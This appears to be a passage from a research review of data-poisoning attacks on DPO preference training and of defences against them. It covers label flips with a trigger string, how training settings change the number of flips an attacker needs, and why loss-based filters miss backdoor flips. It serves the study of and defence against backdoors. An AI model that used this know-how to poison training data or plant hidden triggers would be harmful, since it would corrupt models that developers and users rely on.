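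The second is the margin at the target, which equals beta times the shift in log odds. When beta is low, an attacker needs a smaller margin, and therefore fewer votes, to produce a given change in the policy.

In the example of 1,000 votes, suppose the reference model gives A and B equal chances, and the attacker wants B to have a 98.2% chance, a shift of 4 in the log odds. At beta 1, the margin must also be 4, so 98.2% of the votes must favour B. At beta 0.1, the margin must be only 0.4, so 59.9% of the votes are enough. The table gives the number of flips needed, using the same single feature as before.

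| Beta | No quadratic penalty | Lambda 1 | Lambda 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 882 | 883 | 892 |
| 0.5 | 781 | 783 | 801 |
| 0.1 | 499 | 509 | 599 |
| 0.01 | 410 | 510 | Impossible |

Lowering beta always makes this target easier to reach without the penalty, but with the penalty it makes the target easier to reach at first and then harder. With the penalty, the target is easiest to reach when beta is about 0.03 for a lambda of 1 and about 0.1 for a lambda of 10. In the bottom right cell, the attacker would need to flip 1,410 votes for A, but there are only 900.

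Pathmanathan and colleagues do not mention a quadratic penalty in their training set-up. If they used none, only the effect of the margin applied, and it makes lower values of beta more dangerous. A smaller beta also shrinks every gradient, which could have offered some protection, but their optimizer, RMSprop, probably removed it. RMSprop divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so shrinking every gradient hardly changes the size of the steps. With a smaller beta, the margins also grow more slowly, so the weights stay close to one half for longer and the policy keeps moving. This agrees with their explanation of the result.

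A lower beta favours the preference that most labels support. This helps the attacker on prompts with a trigger, where every label is flipped, and the 2024 tests of beta used triggers. On ordinary prompts with scattered flips, most labels are still correct, so a lower beta favours the correct preference.

But a larger move doesn't necessarily make a better model. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. When they randomly flipped 40% of the labels, the model did worse than one trained on clean labels, and lowering beta did not make up the difference. A lower beta can move the model further, but it can't correct the direction of the move when random flips have made it worse. They also found that the policy moved away from the reference model more slowly over one epoch when 10% or 30% of the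 labels were flipped. This is expected, because at the start of training random flips of 10% and 30% reduce the average gradient by 20% and 60%.

In the same study, lower values of beta worked better when the data used for fine-tuning before DPO were poor, because the policy had to move further from a bad reference model. A developer who lowers beta for that reason might also make a backdoor easier to plant, though Wu, Xie and colleagues did not test attacks.

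In the last column of the SHP results, the quadratic penalty cut the effect of the targeted flips from 0.289 to 0.130 but doubled the divergence under random flips, because the penalty alone moved the policy by 0.069 when no labels were flipped. Yang and colleagues set lambda to 0.001 in a loss averaged over 160,000 comparisons. This is equivalent to a lambda of 160 in a summed loss like the one in the lower bound, so lambda values from different papers are not directly comparable.

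### Policies that are neural networks

For a neural network, a flip still changes the gradient by exactly $\beta d_\theta$ because the two weights still sum to 1. At any given point in training, the size of the shift therefore doesn't depend directly on the margin. But $d_\theta$ now depends on the current parameters, so its length and direction can change as the network learns. An attacker who adds up these vectors before training may be adding the wrong ones.

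Yang and colleagues describe three obstacles to extending their theory. The attacker has to compute a separate gradient for every comparison, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. Cancelling the gradient at the target means training could stop there, but doesn't guarantee that it will. And a small leftover gradient no longer guarantees that the trained policy is close to the target.

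The defence paper includes a small test with a network of eight hidden units that scores each response from 32 fixed numbers. The network has 272 trainable weights, compared with about 65,500 in the LoRA correction to a single matrix in the 2024 experiments. Yang and colleagues trained a target on completely reversed labels, computed the vectors at that target, and chose 30% of 6,000 SHP labels to flip. The flips left 9.7% of the target gradient uncancelled, and after training, the policy's average KL divergence from the clean policy was 0.213. The attack therefore still works when the vectors can change, at least in a tiny network with a large share of the labels flipped.

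Nonlinearity may also affect DPO and reward models differently. In DPO, the vector comes from the probabilities of every token in the two answers, so longer answers might produce larger shifts. In a reward model, it comes from two overall scores. The same 212 flips could push in nearly the same direction in one model and in scattered directions in the other. In the extreme case, their combined effect would differ by a factor of about 15. Training a DPO model and a reward model from the same language model, then measuring how closely the vectors align within each, would show whether this contributes to DPO's weakness.

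## 2024 to 2026: Whether modified DPO losses and data filters remove the weakness

DPO might be easy to corrupt because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons, or only because its standard loss treats every label as correct. If the loss is the cause, a developer could fix the problem by changing the loss or discarding suspicious comparisons. Researchers have tested several such defences since 2024. Some work well against one kind of flip and badly against another, and most of the tests use flip rates of at least 5%, compared with 0.5% in Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack.

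### Why a high loss is a poor sign of a flip

The simplest way to filter the data is to train a model and discard the comparisons with the highest loss. This would work well if the model were trained on clean data, because flipping the label on a clear-cut pair greatly increases its loss.

The developer, however, has only the poisoned data. A model that has learned the trigger from those data ranks the harmful answer higher whenever the string appears, so the flipped labels have a low loss. The comparisons with the highest loss are then unflipped ones that are difficult or ambiguous. An older approach that Pathmanathan and colleagues mention, comparing each record with similar ones, has a related problem. A flipped label on an ordinary prompt should stand out among correct labels on similar prompts, but 212 prompts that end in the same string may be one another's nearest neighbours, and their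 labels all agree.

Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a gradual version of the high-loss filter. It keeps every comparison but gives less weight to those with a high loss. At Yang and colleagues' setting, each comparison's weight is proportional to the probability that the model gives its recorded label. When they flipped 30% of the SHP labels to push the policy towards the reversed target, the policy trained with Dr. DPO had a KL divergence of 1.066 from the clean policy, compared with 0.289 for standard DPO. They attribute this to the flipped comparisons becoming easy to fit, after which Dr. DPO can give them more weight than the honest ones.

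### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a different correction in 2024. It assumes that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of having been flipped, below one half. Let $m$ be the implicit-reward margin under the recorded label, and let $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ be the usual DPO loss. The corrected loss, as Yang and colleagues write it, is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{corr}}(m)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

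When the corrected loss is averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, leaving exactly the loss on the original label. The gradient of standard DPO pushes the model towards a recorded label with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and the corrected loss adds the constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to that weight for every comparison.

In a log-linear policy, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, so random flips shift it, on average, by $\varepsilon$ times the clean data's average vector. The added constant shifts the gradient by the same amount in the opposite direction. But that direction comes from the recorded labels, and the constant cancels the shift only if the flips are independent of the content of the comparisons. If an attacker chooses flips that reverse the average direction of the recorded labels, the correction pushes the model further in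 the wrong direction.

The SHP results fit this account. Yang and colleagues gave the corrected loss the true flip rate of 30%. With random flips, its divergence from the clean policy was 0.010, compared with 0.041 for standard DPO, and was the lowest of any method they tested. But it increased the divergence relative to standard DPO from 0.155 to 0.304 when they flipped the labels with the longest feature differences, and from 0.289 to 1.079 when they chose the flips for the target.

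At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the correction would hardly matter, because it adds only 0.005 to weights that range from 0 to 1. That small increase helps the attacker on prompts with the trigger, where every recorded label is flipped. If a developer instead set $\varepsilon$ to 39%, one estimate of the share of wrong labels in Anthropic's data, the correction would add 1.77 to every weight, including those of the attacker's comparisons.

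*PoisonBench* included this loss, under the name rDPO, in its test of flips with a trigger. The correction reduced the damage only slightly.

### Estimating which labels are flipped

*When Human Preferences Flip*, which appeared in December 2025, drops the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. It supposes that people first choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that some outside cause, such as a distracted annotator or deliberate tampering, then flips the label with a probability that depends on the comparison. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded label and $\varepsilon_x$ is the estimated chance that this particular label is flipped, the loss is

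$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big).$$

A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities that the language model gives them, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model.

The flip-aware loss gives less weight than standard DPO to labels that contradict the model, whereas the noise-corrected loss gives them more. For example, when a recorded label contradicts the model by a margin of 3 and the chance of a flip is 30%, the comparison's weight is 0.95 under standard DPO, 1.70 under the noise-corrected loss and 0.06 under the flip-aware loss. If the estimated chance of a flip exceeds one half, the flip-aware loss trains the model towards the answer recorded as rejected.

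The researchers trained Pythia-1B for one epoch with 0% to 40% of the labels flipped. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's data with much clearer differences between the two answers in each pair.

| Loss | UltraFeedback: 0%, 20%, 40% | HH_Golden: 0%, 20%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
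| DPO | 68.2, 58.6, 51.9 | 98.9, 83.5, 58.6 |
| SimPO | 63.6, 57.8, 51.8 | 98.3, 82.8, 60.9 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 70.1, 61.7, 47.7 | 96.8, 87.8, 56.8 |
| Flip-aware DPO | 73.1, 69.8, 70.8 | 99.6, 98.1, 98.8 |

The flip-aware loss also helped larger models. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 65.0% to 78.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 62.1% to 78.5% in Mistral-7B.

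*When Human Preferences Flip* concludes that DPO and SimPO are the most sensitive to flipped labels. The win rates on HH_Golden, which measure answer quality, support this. With 10% of the labels flipped, DPO's win rate against the fine-tuned starting model fell from 87% to 34%, and SimPO's fell from 65% to 30%. Noise-corrected DPO's rose from 77% to 83%, and flip-aware DPO's stayed at 89%. The accuracy figures don't clearly support the conclusion, because noise-corrected DPO has the lowest accuracy on both datasets when 40% of the labels are flipped.

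The test favours the flip-aware loss, because the researchers generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that the loss uses, flipping every comparison with a predicted flip probability above 0.8. To make the task harder, they let the flip-aware method use only the lengths of the answers.

The labels alone aren't enough to tell whether people prefer B on a prompt or prefer A and an attacker flipped every vote, because replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$ leaves the loss unchanged. The paper's guarantee that training recovers the clean solution assumes accurate flip probabilities, and its guarantee for the flip probabilities assumes an accurate preference model.

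The method relies on the language model learning general patterns before it memorizes errors, so a warm-up stage fits the flip model to what the language model has learned early in training. When 20% of the HH_Golden labels were flipped, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

A trigger would probably be hard for this method to detect. None of its features records whether the prompt contains a particular string, and adding SUDO to a prompt doesn't change the length of either answer. Selecting the pairs with the widest margins might affect the implicit-reward features, but the tests with artificial flips didn't use those features.

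### Removing the comparisons that could do the most damage

Yang and colleagues' method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect, whether or not anyone has flipped them. It scores each comparison by the length of its fixed gradient shift, $s_i=\beta\lVert\Delta\psi_i\rVert$. Swapping the two answers reverses the shift but doesn't change its length, so the developer can compute the score from poisoned data. Soft-Trim-K keeps the same comparisons but gives them less weight the higher they score.

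The developer has to choose a $K$ at least as large as the number of flips. Sort the $N$ scores from the largest, $s_{(1)}$, to the smallest. The gradient that Trim-K follows then differs from the gradient on the full clean data by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{cost of removing clean data}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\,s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

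The second term depends on the largest score left after trimming. If a few comparisons have unusually long vectors, removing them greatly reduces what the attacker can do.

This bound alone is not enough to show that Trim-K is safer than no defence. Without trimming, $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is never more than the bound's first term. If beta is 1, the 212 highest scores among 42,537 comparisons are all 2, and the next is 1, the limit without a defence is 0.010. With Trim-K, the surviving attack contributes at most 0.005, but the clean-data term contributes up to 0.015. Trimming helps only if the actual effect of losing those comparisons is well below its limit, as it would be if the model learned much the same from them as from the rest. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantees don't provide a ranking of the defences.

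The experimental results depend heavily on the attack. The table gives the divergence from the clean policy on SHP with 30% of the labels flipped, including the earlier DPO results. WDPO is an existing method designed to handle differences between training data and later use.

| Method | Random flips | Longest feature differences | Chosen for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
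| DPO with a quadratic penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

When the attacker flipped the labels with the longest feature differences, Trim-K removed every flip. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and Trim-K produced the same figure when no labels had been flipped.

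Against flips chosen for the target, Trim-K did worse than no defence. It removed 42% of the flips, which lowered their share of the data from 30% to 25%. But it also removed 27,768 correctly labelled comparisons with large effects, and the harm from losing them evidently outweighed the benefit of removing the flips. Trim-K combined with the quadratic penalty did better than no defence, but most of the improvement came from the penalty, which reduced the divergence to 0.130 by itself. Adding trimming lowered it only to 0.118.

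WDPO did best against the targeted flips, but its divergence was already 0.096 with no flipped labels. WDPO's extra loss term grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, so the method may resist bad labels partly by learning less from all labels.

### Lower flip rates and the wrong K

Yang and colleagues also tested the defences against different numbers of targeted flips on three datasets. They measured divergence on the two answers in each held-out pair, so their figures can't be compared with those above.

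| Dataset and flip rate | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with the penalty | Trim-K with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP, 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic, 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic, 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

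With 30% of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty greatly reduced the divergence on all three datasets. With 5% flipped, it at least doubled the divergence, because the penalty changed the policy more than the attack did. Soft-Trim-K without the penalty was slightly better than standard DPO on the Anthropic data at 5% (0.014), but not on the other two datasets. At 0.5%, flips without a trigger would presumably do even less harm, leaving even less for these defences to prevent.

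A developer wouldn't know $K$. With 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues tried assumed rates from 0% to 32%. A larger $K$ generally made Trim-K worse without the penalty but made little difference with it. On the Anthropic data without the penalty, the divergence rose from 0.082 to 0.110. They picked the best $K$ by comparing each policy with the clean policy, which a developer under attack wouldn't have. In 21 of 36 cases, the best $K$ was below the true number of flips, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

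The fixed scores are exact only for log-linear policies. In the small network with eight hidden units, the penalty reduced the divergence under 30% targeted flips from 0.213 to 0.141, and adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115. Also recomputing the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106. These results are encouraging, but the network is far smaller than any language model.

### Limiting how confident the model can become

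Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, prepare for the worst case instead of estimating what happened. Their full method allows for changes in the mix of user groups, the prompts and the preferences, but their poisoning tests use only the part that deals with preferences. It supposes that an adversary may flip each label with a probability of up to $\rho$. The adversary gains from a flip only when the model agrees with the recorded label, so the worst-case loss is

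$$\ell(m)+\rho\,\max(m,0).$$

The standard loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is 2.197 when $\rho$ is 0.1. For positive margins it is identical to label smoothing, a change to DPO that Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. *When Human Preferences Flip* found that label smoothing did only slightly better than standard DPO, with 53.9% accuracy against 51.9% on UltraFeedback when 40% of the labels were flipped.

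Jian and Yang trained Llama-3.2-1B on short texts in which the preferred answer expressed more fear and, to a lesser extent, more anger. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels, either at random or on the pairs with the widest reward margins. Every method got worse as the flip rate rose. Noise-corrected DPO performed best against random flips. Against wide-margin flips, Dr. DPO performed well at low rates and TPO performed best at higher ones. The wide-margin attack is similar to how Pathmanathan and colleagues selected pairs, but Jian and Yang used no trigger, and their lowest flip rate was 20 times as high.

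A limit on the margin might not stop a backdoor. In an exact solution with beta at 0.1, a margin of 2.197 in the attacker's favour still shifts the log odds by 21.97. Raising $\rho$ to 0.2, the largest value Jian and Yang tried, reduces the shift to 13.86. With two possible answers, that shift still raises the probability of the harmful one from 2% under the reference model to above 99.99%. The limit may help more in short training runs or with a higher beta.

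### Defences for reward models

Most of these defences would work in much the same way for a reward model. The noise-corrected loss, the flip-aware loss and the limit on the margin all depend on the margin between two answers, which a developer can compute from a reward model's scores. *When Human Preferences Flip* derives its loss for reward models first and then adapts it to DPO, although its main experiments cover only DPO. For linear rewards and log-linear policies with the same features, Trim-K would remove the same comparisons in both methods, because its scores would differ only by a factor of beta.

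*When Human Preferences Flip* describes a 2024 defence for reward models, by Bukharin and colleagues, that learns the label errors together with the reward function and assumes that errors are sparse. An attack on 0.5% of the comparisons fits that assumption better than it fits a uniform flip rate. The method could still miss flips that consistently accompany a trigger, as could Mandal and colleagues' method of trimming unlikely labels.

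Even if a defended form of DPO withstood a higher poisoning rate than standard DPO, that would not show that the reward-model pipeline had lost its advantage, because the same defence might also strengthen the reward model. Yang and colleagues compare their defences only with other forms of DPO, as do Jian and Yang, and neither group tests a trigger.

The pipeline does allow one precaution that DPO can't copy, because a developer can run PPO on trusted prompts instead of the annotators' own.
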